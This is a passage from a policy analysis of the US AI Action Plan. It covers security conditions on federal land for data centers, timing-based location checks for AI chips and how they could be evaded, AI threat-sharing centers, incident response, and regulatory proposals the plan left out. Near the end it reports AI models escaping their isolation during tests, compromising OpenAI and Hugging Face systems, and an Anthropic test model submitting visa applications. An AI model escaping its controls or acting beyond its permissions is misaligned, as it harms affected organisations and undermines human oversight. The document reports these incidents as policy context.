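Congress's annual defense law, which Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it buys, covering insider threats, tampering and theft. The Pentagon can put such requirements into its contracts, so the framework could bind AI developers, which the plan does not do.

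### Conditions on federal land

IFP, the think tank that had catalogued the public comments, proposed that the government lease federal land to AI companies for private data centers and require security measures in the leases. A company that disliked the terms could build elsewhere, so the proposal needed no new regulation. But it would give Washington leverage over developers that wanted a fast route to construction.

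Ball told Statecraft that he understood the reason for cybersecurity guarantees but distrusted putting them in leases of federal land, because the government, as landlord, could add whatever other terms it liked. He said real estate developers already consider the government a terrible tenant, and suggested it would be a bad landlord too. He also doubted that a lack of land was holding back construction, and thought people would see data centers on public land as a sacrifice for the benefit of distant billionaires.

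Order 14141 partly supports his main objection. Besides security measures, its conditions for companies on federal sites included matching their electricity use with new clean power, following labor standards and buying some American-made chips. A future president could attach conditions of any kind in the same way.

In an editor's note to the interview, IFP agreed that private land is available across the country. IFP values federal land because one authority can approve the site, the permits and the construction, and can use its other powers to improve AI policy. The government can also use its national security powers to speed up the work.

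IFP and Ball disagreed partly about how far to trust officials. IFP assumed they could limit themselves to the conditions that matter, while Ball expected the list of conditions to grow under a different administration. But the plan offers no other way to require security at private data centers, so rejecting the leases meant relying on companies to protect themselves. IFP has the better argument on this point, at least if the theft of a frontier model would be as damaging as the plan's language suggests.

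The plan kept a short action on making federal land available for data centers, with a separate one on keeping foreign adversaries' technology out of American AI infrastructure. In September 2025 the Energy Department invited proposals for data centers at the Idaho National Laboratory and required each to include a security plan. IFP's idea therefore survived in a weak form at one site. Requiring a security plan doesn't ensure that the plan is good, and it is less demanding than a government standard.

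### How a chip can confirm where it is

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but it has little way of knowing where a chip goes after a legal sale. Compute researcher Erich Grunewald told Transformer in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smugglers usually buy through a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia. They then relabel the chips and ship them to China, and the shell company disappears.

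GPS is a poor way to verify a chip's location, because its signals don't reliably reach the inside of a data center and anyone can fake them with about $200 of equipment. The 2024 IAPS paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends timing signals instead. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a request, and the chip returns a cryptographic signature that proves its identity. The server measures the round-trip time and halves it to get the one-way time.

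Signals in fiber-optic cable travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers in a millisecond (a thousandth of a second). The chip cannot be farther away than a signal could have gone in the measured time:

maximum distance in kilometers = one-way time in milliseconds × 200

IAPS applied this to real network measurements. Suppose a company says its chip is in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The one-way time between data centers in the two cities averages 4.665 milliseconds, so the chip is at most 933 kilometers from Osaka. That is more than the actual distance of about 400 kilometers because internet traffic takes detours and waits in network equipment, but the limit is tight enough to make it implausible that the chip is in China.

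Now suppose the company has resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The time from Osaka rises to 24.24 milliseconds, and the limit on its distance rises to 4,848 kilometers. The answers are too slow for a chip in Tokyo, which gives inspectors a reason to visit. They don't prove that the chip is in China, because the same circle contains South Korea and the Philippines.

The method works because delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, and a smuggler can easily slow down the chip's answers but would find it much harder to speed them up. Near a border, the timing has to be very precise. The Polish city of Gdańsk is about 100 kilometers from Russia's Kaliningrad region, and a signal covers that distance in half a millisecond, so a landmark would have to be very close to the chip for its timing to distinguish the two places.

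A capable government could still cheat. It might rent a private fiber line with less delay than the public internet, use radio or laser links, which carry signals faster than fiber, or hack the landmarks. IAPS considered using the speed of light in a vacuum as the limit, since no signal can travel faster, but the Tokyo chip's circle would then grow to about 1,400 kilometers and include parts of China. IAPS expected this stricter test to often fail to clear chips that were in the right place, perhaps more than half the time. It compared location checks to a spam filter, which is useful even though skilled senders get past it.

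Some ways to evade the test don't involve signal times. A chip in Malaysia passes even if a Chinese company rents it over the internet. The test can't locate a chip that never connects to a landmark, though the missing connection could be a reason for an inspection.

Estimates of the cost have risen. IAPS first estimated that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million, with a few dozen landmarks at most. Transformer later cited an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". These sums are small for the chip industry, and the debate is less about running costs than about the effect on customers.

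### Where the idea came from

Location checks began partly as a way to supervise AI development. In 2023 the researchers Yonadav Shavit and Mauricio Baker suggested central registers of AI chips in papers on how governments could check that others were following AI rules. The IAPS paper also proposed looking for large clusters of chips, which might be a sign that someone was training a powerful model. It described catching smugglers as one of several uses for location checks, and the easiest to achieve soon.

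The people involved formed a small network. In January 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers published *Secure, Governable Chips* at CNAS, and the IAPS paper borrowed its classification of attackers. Fist later moved to IFP, where he became the main advocate for the federal leases that Ball rejected. Withers was still at CNAS when the plan came out, and welcomed its action on location checks because he thought the idea was underexplored.

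By early May 2025 the idea had reached Congress. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who had worked as a particle physicist and designed chips, wanted rules to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. He told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

That month Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and a House version followed. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, the bill required security mechanisms in the most advanced chips before export and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* adds that Cotton's version gave companies 180 days to include location checks. It also required the Commerce Department to study further protections, such as ways to prevent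 tampering.

Cotton is a security hawk, as were many of the bill's supporters, but the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, CAIS Action Fund, supported it too. The fund's *The Chip Security Act* argued that with location checks, officials would not have to choose between broad export bans and widespread smuggling, and American companies could sell more chips abroad. The center is best known for a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, but here its lobbying arm argued for exports and competitiveness.

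Most of Ball's draft existed by late April, before the bill, and none of his known earlier proposals mentioned location checks. The request may have come from the March comments, one of the agencies or someone in Congress, but no public account identifies the source. The plan is weaker than the bill because it only asks agencies to "explore" location features.

Ball told Statecraft that this was one of the plan's more controversial parts and that officials meant the word sincerely. He said he was "not technical enough" to know what was feasible, or whether some versions would create a security weakness, and thought the White House should bring its experts together to find out. He said the plan takes no position on which chips the country should restrict, but officials should be able to tell when somebody breaks the law, whatever it is.

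Researchers close to AI safety contributed more to location checks than to any other provision in this group. No chip company is known to have asked for the checks, and Nvidia, the largest maker, resisted them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, had reason to want them but little capacity to develop them. If safety groups had stayed silent in 2025, the plan might still have had a 70% chance of mentioning location checks, because Congress and the China hawks were already pushing for them. Without the research of 2023 and 2024, the chance might have been about 30%.

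### Nvidia's objections

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". By then Singapore had charged three men with fraud in a case reportedly linked to smuggled chips, and the Financial Times later found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. In October 2026 Nvidia made a narrower claim, that diversion was "insignificant" compared with China's own computing capacity. CSET calls it "indisputable" that buyers are diverting chips to China, but says nobody knows how many.

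Nvidia's second objection is about security. After Chinese authorities questioned whether its chips were safe, the company said they had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have any. A hacker who found a kill switch could use it to disable chips remotely. CAIS Action Fund answered that the bill explicitly does not require a kill switch, and that checking signal times reveals only a chip's approximate location.

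Timing a signal to check a chip's location doesn't require a kill switch, but the researchers who developed the idea considered one. The IAPS paper discussed disabling or slowing down a chip whose location nobody could verify, and Foster wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. A foreign customer could reasonably ask whether a location check would be the first step toward remote control.

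Trade groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, wrote to Congress in July 2025 to call the tracking requirements "burdensome" and ask for a technical review first. Tracking could also lead foreign buyers to distrust American chips and turn to Huawei, which would work against the plan's goal of spreading American AI. Joseph Hoefer argued in Tech Policy Press that tracking would create new vulnerabilities and impose major costs on trusted American companies. He preferred better vetting of customers, closer oversight of resellers and more monitoring of cloud services. These measures could catch people who rent chips remotely, which location checks can't do, but they depend on investigators and cooperative foreign governments.

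The claim that location checks are impractical has become harder to defend. By 2025, researchers had demonstrated a version of these checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. In December that year, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and can show which country the chips are in. The company would not say whether the tool could help prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

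In November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that Foster is the only source for the account, that Nvidia put nothing in writing and that the company did not respond to requests for confirmation.

### The Chip Security Act since the plan

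Soon after the plan came out, Tom's Hardware reported that the White House was considering ways to track chips, including signal timing. But the administration was also relaxing some controls on sales to China. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that location checks make sense only if the government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that it might soon stop caring.

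Congress continued to pursue the idea. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act*, opens by stating that American technology should be the foundation of AI worldwide, which is also the plan's argument for exports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the *Chip Security Act* page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), the case gave the effort new urgency.

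John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement that the bill advanced Trump's Action Plan "by implementing location verification". The plan had recommended only exploring it. Supporters of a binding rule could still use the plan to show Republicans that the president was on their side, which may have been the provision's most useful effect.

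The committee's text is milder than the bill of May 2025. It gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and only "to the maximum extent practicable". The department may choose periodic audits at the buyer's site instead of signal timing. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. The Semiconductor Industry Association still opposed the bill that month, calling its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

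CSET's study is more favorable. It recommends signal timing backed by physical inspections, and would let companies try different methods before the government settles on one. A trusted third party would run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest, and a single body would stay responsible for each chip's location even as the chip changed hands. CSET concludes that the system would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report for IAPS, gives policymakers several options for checks that the government could introduce in about a year.

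In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a separate bill that would reward whistleblowers who report illegal chip exports, as Senator Warner's office announced in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

By July the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures looked likely to become part of the Senate's annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026, quoting Politico). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last needed to attach them. One of the other two measures would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

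The Chip Security Act has a good chance of becoming law because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. But as of early December 2026, it is still a proposal, and no federal law requires location verification for chips. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would keep an advanced chip from connecting until someone had verified its license to operate.

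## Sharing threat information and responding to incidents

Three neighboring sections in the plan's second pillar call on agencies to prepare for security failures. Their eight actions cover warnings about attacks, the reliability of the government's own AI systems, and the response to incidents. Cybersecurity officials were responsible for these subjects long before safety advocates took an interest in them, so the sections are a good test of whether agencies would have produced text on AI risk on their own.

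### What the plan asks of agencies

One section of the plan deals with critical infrastructure, meaning services such as power, banking and hospitals. It calls for the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC, with CAISI and the National Cyber Director. The department would also write guidance for companies on vulnerabilities specific to AI, and agencies would share flaws they already know of with companies. The White House reasoned that AI tools can help the many infrastructure owners with little money defend themselves, but that attackers can target those tools too.

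Under the section on incident response, NIST would work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to add AI to response teams' standards and equipment, including the "fly-away kits" they carry to victims' sites. CISA would revise the playbooks that federal agencies follow after a cyberattack. An agency's security chief would have to consult its chief AI officer, its senior privacy official and CAISI. The Defense Department, Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence would share information on AI vulnerabilities under Executive Order 14306, a cybersecurity order Trump signed in June 2025.

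The other two actions concern AI that the government uses for defense and intelligence. The Pentagon would keep refining its responsible AI toolkits, and the intelligence agencies would get a common standard on AI assurance, meaning the evidence that justifies trusting a system.

### How a sharing center works

Health-ISAC, a nonprofit founded in 2010 and funded by its members, does this work for hospitals, insurers and drug makers. If a hospital receives an email with a malicious attachment, its security staff can record the sender's address, the server that the attachment tries to contact, and the file's hash, a short string of characters that identifies the file. They send these details to Health-ISAC, which can remove the hospital's name, add what its analysts know and warn the other members. Those members' software can then block the file before anyone opens it. Attackers reuse their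 tools because new ones cost money, so one victim's report can protect hundreds of organizations.

An AI center could handle some threats in the same way, such as a booby-trapped model on a public download site. Others, such as new jailbreaks, fit the system less well, because there is no file to block and a slightly different wording may work just as well. The lasting fix may be to retrain the model, which only its developer can do. A warning sent to thousands of companies could also show attackers what to try.

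The AI center would be the first to cover a technology instead of a sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A bank whose chatbot came under attack might therefore have to report to both the financial center and the AI center.

### What agencies had already done

Nearly everything in the three sections extends earlier government work. The table also shows the outside requests known to match.

| In the plan | Earlier government work | Known outside request |
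|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | Sector centers since the late 1990s; CISA's AI playbook, January 2025 | True Ventures, March 2025 |
| Guidance on AI vulnerabilities | Joint advice on securing AI systems, April 2024, and AI data, May 2025 | None |
| AI in CISA's response playbooks | The playbooks, 2021; AI exercises, 2024 | Americans for Responsible Innovation, on incident response in general |
| Sharing under order 14306 | Biden's order 14144, January 2025 | None |
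| Refining the Pentagon's toolkits | Responsible AI toolkit, 2023 | None |
| Intelligence standard on AI assurance | Ethics principles, 2020; Intelligence Community Directive 505 | None |

In May 1998, Bill Clinton's Presidential Decision Directive 63 encouraged industries to form centers for sharing threat information, and banks opened one the next year. Later administrations kept the model, and by 2025 there were more than 20 centers.

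CISA began to apply the idea to AI in 2024 with two tabletop exercises, in which officials and companies talked through an invented emergency. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*, the aims included finding out what information the two sides needed from each other and how companies would respond to an AI incident that unfolded in stages. On 14 January 2025, CISA (2025) released a playbook based on this work. It explains how companies can voluntarily report AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which legal protections apply, and what the agency does with a report. The playbook, released more than three weeks before OSTP asked the public for ideas, already covered much of what an AI-ISAC would do, but without a separate organization.

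Order 14306 has the clearest history. Two days after CISA released its playbook, Biden signed Executive Order 14144 on cybersecurity. One clause told the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence to include AI in their normal work on software flaws, from tracking incidents to sharing the signs of an attack. Order 14306, signed by Trump, removed or rewrote much of Biden's order but kept this clause and set a deadline of 1 November 2025. The plan then named the same three bodies and cited Trump's order, so the clause needed no outside proposal to get there.

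The two actions on defense and intelligence also build on work from Trump's first term. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and the intelligence agencies published theirs that July. Under the plan, the Pentagon is to "continue" with its toolkits, and the assurance standard falls under an existing intelligence directive.

The wording suggests that officials contributed to these sections, since few outsiders would have thought to tell agencies to update their "subordinate playbooks" or known which intelligence directive should cover an assurance standard. Ball could have found these details in public documents, but the agencies could easily have supplied them during clearance.

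### Did any outside request come first?

Among safety groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has the most direct claim to this part of the plan, because MacKenzie listed "federal capacity for AI incident response" among the ARI proposals that the plan included. But the plan has a section titled "Promote Mature Federal Capacity for AI Incident Response", and MacKenzie wrote after the plan's release, so the simplest explanation is that the phrase came from the plan. Even if ARI used the phrase earlier, CISA had run its exercises before the consultation opened.

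Before 2025, cybersecurity specialists in and out of government were working on similar ideas for sharing information about AI security. In May 2024 senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced a bill that would have added AI to the government's vulnerability databases and created a public database for voluntary reports of AI security and safety incidents. That October MITRE, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers, started a scheme for companies to share anonymous reports of attacks on AI systems. Both came after CISA's first AI guidance, and MITRE's scheme also came after CISA's exercises.

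The AI-ISAC's origin is the least certain. No agency is known to have proposed a separate center for AI before the plan, and Ball could have gotten the idea from True Ventures' comment. But the government had used such centers for 27 years, so someone at Homeland Security might have thought of creating one for AI.

If safety groups had sent no comments in 2025, there is perhaps a 95% chance that the plan would still have told agencies to share AI vulnerabilities and update their playbooks, and an 85% chance that it would have proposed the center. Without the advocates' earlier work, both figures would probably be only a few points lower. Biden's 2023 order on AI, which advocates helped shape, gave CISA more AI work, but security researchers had been studying attacks on machine learning for years before that.

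The R Street Institute's response fits this account. It discussed the center, the playbooks and the assurance standard together as cybersecurity measures, alongside the plan's rules on foreign equipment in data centers.

### Two kinds of incident

A cyber incident involves someone breaking into a computer system, damaging it or using it without permission. Safety advocates usually use "AI incident" more broadly, and the term can include harm from a system that nobody attacked. If a hospital's software puts the wrong patients at the front of the queue after an update, that is an AI incident, but it is a cyber incident only if somebody tampered with the software.

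The plan explains its incident response section in broad terms, as a way to limit the damage to critical services "if systems fail", whatever the cause. The actions it lists are narrower, because they work through cybersecurity teams, CISA's playbooks and vulnerability sharing. The plan also leaves out the national incident database that three think tanks had requested.

One incident in July 2026 was both an ordinary break-in for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a loss of control by OpenAI over its own system, with no human attacker to identify. OpenAI said that its models had bypassed the controls isolating them during internal cybersecurity tests, and had compromised parts of its own research systems and those of Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) adds that Hugging Face reported an intrusion by an autonomous agent, which reached some internal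 datasets and service credentials.

A sharing center could have spread Hugging Face's warning to other possible victims. But OpenAI held the most useful information, about why the models escaped and whether other models might. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, writes that OpenAI and other companies later disclosed a series of similar escapes. Many of these disclosures came weeks or months late, and some companies spoke up only once outside researchers had discovered the escape. The agencies' work had prepared them for attackers but had not given them a way to learn promptly about escapes like these.

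### What happened to the center

In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then in charge of CISA's cybersecurity division, told reporters that a draft memo on the AI-ISAC was going through the government and that he knew of no launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quotes him calling the memo "pre-decisional", with several options still open. One question was how to balance government and industry leadership, since companies run most of the existing centers but the plan puts Homeland Security in charge. Andersen wanted to avoid copying what companies already had, and to make the center good enough that they wouldn't later set up "a separate, parallel group".

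The government had not announced a launch by mid-November 2026, almost 16 months after the plan came out. It is unclear whether CISA has revised its response playbooks or whether the intelligence agencies have published their assurance standard.

CISA had become much weaker in the meantime, losing about a third of its staff in 2025. Its last Senate-confirmed director left in January of that year. When the White House began calling technology companies in spring 2026 about models that could find and exploit software flaws, Andersen took part but had little influence, according to a source in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Another source described CISA as "at the table, not in the game". Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that gutting agencies undermines trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI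 risks.

The cuts probably slowed the center, but there is no direct evidence that they caused the delay. The reasons Andersen gave for the delay in February were about design. A center that depends on companies' trust is also hard to build when its sponsor is short of staff and has little say in policy.

### Gold Eagle

Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models, created something similar, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The order put the Treasury in charge and gave CISA a consulting role. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws, confirms that they are real, and helps decide which ones to fix first.

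It opened on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, 12 days after the order's deadline. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities from several industries, and named CISA among the agencies involved. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) described Gold Eagle as a way for AI developers and providers of essential services to share information, which is close to the purpose of the AI-ISAC. The White House's announcement did not mention the AI-ISAC.

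Gold Eagle and the plan's AI-ISAC overlap only partly. Gold Eagle deals with flaws in any software, especially those that advanced models can now find in large numbers, whereas the AI-ISAC would cover threats involving AI, including attacks on AI systems. It would cover a poisoned training set, for example, even if the software around it had no flaws.

Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programs. Andersen took time over the AI-ISAC partly to avoid duplicating existing programs.

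### Reports from AI companies

In autumn 2026 the White House began to address a wider range of AI incidents. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days to decide how the government should handle advanced AI. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, would build a system for AI companies to alert the government to breaches, jailbreaks and other problems. The group's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, an incident that the plan's cybersecurity provisions would hardly have covered.

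The force discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, so there was no legal penalty for ignoring the warning. It agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects. The summer's escapes seem to have moved officials toward this kind of reporting more than the plan's text or the advocates' 2025 comments did.

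CISA was absent from the White House's public discussions of its AI task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

Companies' willingness to report also depends on the law. In March 2025 Homeland Security ended the council through which it had met infrastructure companies since 2006, along with legal protections that let executives talk openly about attacks. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, began in July 2026 without those protections. In Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the group's chief security officer, Errol Weiss, said the government had to deal with the legal risks that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, told CyberScoop it was still unclear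 whether the new council would improve on the old one. He expects the government eventually to treat companies like OpenAI and Anthropic as critical infrastructure.

The main protection that remains is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange threat information with one another and with the government, and shields them from some lawsuits when they do. The act lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and will expire again on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. On 12 November the task force discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, but it announced no new protection.

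## Proposals that were left out

Everything described so far, from CAISI's tests to the exchange of threat information, is voluntary for AI developers. Several safety groups had asked OSTP for mandatory requirements, but the plan includes none of the main ones, which shows the limits of the groups' influence.

### What the groups requested

METR is a research nonprofit that tests frontier models for their developers, often before release. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) suggested that developers report training runs above a certain size, disclose some of their findings about dangerous abilities, and submit their safety plans to outside review. It presented most of these as steps to "prepare and consider" in case circumstances called for them.

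The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025) made compulsory outside audits its main request. ARI, the advocacy group that later listed which of its proposals were in the plan, had sent OSTP 26 recommendations. The plan left out some of them, including a confidential channel for reporting dangerous behavior by AI, protection for whistleblowers, and weapons safeguards as a condition of government contracts.

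*Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025) asked for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control, compulsory off-switches, a whistleblower program, and a rule that companies report critical security incidents within 72 hours. It came from the Future of Life Institute, known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Van Beek, the institute's head of government affairs, had worked for 20 years for John Thune, now the Senate majority leader, and framed the proposals to appeal to the administration. He presented the moratorium as a way to "protect the presidency" and the whistleblower program partly as a defense against ideological bias. The plan adopted neither the moratorium nor the whistleblower program.

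In its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), ControlAI wanted an independent regulator to license developers and hoped Trump would negotiate an international deal on AI risk that included China. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers AI a threat to human existence, also recommended coordinating with China. Presidents can open such talks without Congress, so the White House evidently didn't want them. The plan treats China as a rival to outcompete.

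The table sorts the main requests by whether the executive branch could have acted alone in 2025. The last column is a judgment, and lawyers would dispute some of it.

| Request | Who asked | Possible without Congress? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of large training runs | METR | Yes, Biden's order had required it |
| Weapons safeguards for government contractors | ARI | Yes |
| Voluntary incident reporting | ARI | Yes |
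| Compulsory incident reporting | Van Beek | Doubtful |
| Compulsory audits | Center for AI Policy | Only for contractors |
| Whistleblower protection | ARI, Van Beek, CSET | Mostly no |
| Licensing of developers | ControlAI | No |
| Moratorium on uncontrollable AI | Van Beek | No |

Liability is missing from the table because none of these groups made it a main request. Google did ask for limits on liability, and the plan moved in that direction. The plan calls for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations, and for the commission to reopen or set aside final orders that burden AI innovation. The law firm Goodwin (2025) called reopening or setting aside final orders a marked departure from traditional practice.

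### How reporting, licensing and whistleblower protection would work

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule to carry out part of Biden's order. According to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), companies would notify the department every quarter if they were training a model, or acquiring a computing cluster, above set thresholds. The department could then ask how they had trained and tested the model.

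METR argued that the government needs reporting to see the most advanced AI development, whatever its policy goals. A few systems that use very large numbers of chips dominate the frontier, so a high reporting threshold would cover their developers and exempt nearly all others.

A threshold based on computing power can miss dangerous systems, however. Americans for Responsible Innovation raised this problem in May 2026, when it welcomed reports that the administration planned to review frontier models. Its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommended selecting developers for review rather than individual models, because a system's abilities now come from a combination of the underlying model, the software around it and the computing power it uses.

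ControlAI's licensing system would require permission before training begins. It had three licenses:

- a training license for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, with a plan for shutting the system down
- a compute license for data centers that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, which would have to track their hardware and check their customers
- an application license for products built on a licensed model

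These thresholds were much lower than the reporting thresholds in Biden's order, which were 10²⁶ operations for training (ten times higher) and 10²⁰ operations per second for clusters (a thousand times higher). A data center at ControlAI's limit would need more than three years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, so the compute license would have covered many operators that could not realistically train a frontier model.

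ControlAI's proposed regulator would have resembled the Securities and Exchange Commission, with commissioners from both parties, and a safety board could have ordered the shutdown of dangerous models. ControlAI argued that nobody knows how to control an AI that can match people at every intellectual task, and that such a system could be only two to four years away. If that is right, checking a model after training may be too late. Readers who doubt it will see a large new agency with the power to stop most advanced AI work in the country.

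Whistleblower protection would cost companies much less. ARI pointed out that AI companies are very secretive, so their employees may be the only people who know about a danger. It wanted the law to protect them even when the activity they report is not clearly illegal, which mattered because few laws governed frontier AI in 2025. ARI's model was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Allegations Program, which takes confidential reports from workers in the nuclear industry.

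### Ball's explanation

In his June 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dean Ball said the plan was "relatively silent" on AI governance, a large part of his work before and after his time in government. He blamed a "tough Overton window" inside the administration, meaning officials at the time would accept only a narrow range of ideas. He also thought governance rules belonged mostly in legislation, which the plan was not supposed to discuss. He now thinks the plan could have included more guidance on what officials should do when AI becomes frightening, including "how not to panic".

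Ball was recalling his reasons a year later, but they can be checked against the requests. The need for legislation explains why many of the proposals were left out. ControlAI asked for a statute, and Van Beek wanted the White House to work with Congress on whistleblowers. ARI wanted more money for the AI Safety Institute, and that funding also depends largely on Congress. Ball's agenda of November 2024 had proposed a law to make frontier companies publish their safety policies, so leaving that out of an executive document was consistent with his views.

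Reporting is different because the executive branch had already required it. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) explains that Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industries important to national defense. By September 2024, the Commerce Department had collected answers to a mandatory survey from major AI developers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Critics doubted that the act authorized this requirement, but no court had blocked it.

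METR wrote that none of its priority actions required new regulatory frameworks. That was too confident about compulsory security standards but right about reporting. Ball knew that reporting rules were an option, since his agenda had called for a new order that kept Biden's. The administration's hostility to those rules therefore better explains why the plan left them out. The plan's first section, in the text reproduced by AGORA, says that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", so a drafter could hardly have revived part of that order in the same document.

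Voluntary incident reporting doesn't fit either explanation well. The confidential channel ARI proposed would have needed little money and no new law, and it would have put no duty on anyone. METR made a similarly modest request, that the government ask developers how much of their research AI was doing. The plan has agencies share information on AI vulnerabilities and study AI's effect on jobs, but it includes neither proposal. Ball has said he ran short of time and wanted a short document, so some proposals may have been left out for no political reason.

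### Conditions on government contracts

The omission of contract conditions is the best evidence that the White House rejected some requests on substance, because the government can decide what it requires of its suppliers, within the limits of procurement law. ARI proposed requiring any federal contractor with a state-of-the-art model to show that the model has robust safeguards against helping to make weapons of mass destruction.

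ARI suggested using an existing test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, developed by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety. It would have been quick to introduce, but its multiple-choice questions measure what a model knows. A model that knows a great deal may still refuse dangerous requests, either consistently or only until somebody finds a jailbreak. The government would have needed a better test of the safeguards.

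The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Letter to OMB Supports AI Testing in Government Procurement* made a broader proposal to the White House budget office. Agencies would test models for errors, obedience to human commands, resistance to attack, dangerous abilities and protection of classified data, and the AI Safety Institute would coordinate the work.

The plan puts an ideological condition on contracts with frontier developers. It tells agencies to contract only with developers of large language models who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and Trump signed an order to that effect the day the plan was released. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler called this provision "remarkably heavy-handed" for a document that mostly removes regulation, in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan* (2025).

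The administration was willing to use federal purchasing to influence how companies build models, but it chose not to do so for weapons risks. It had a mandate on bias, because the order that commissioned the plan had called for AI free from "engineered social agendas". It may also have feared that safety tests would slow agencies' adoption of AI, which the plan was meant to speed up.

Ball objected to the Institute for Progress's security terms for federal land because later officials could add terms of their own. This objection applies equally to the bias rule.

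### What opponents of regulation wanted

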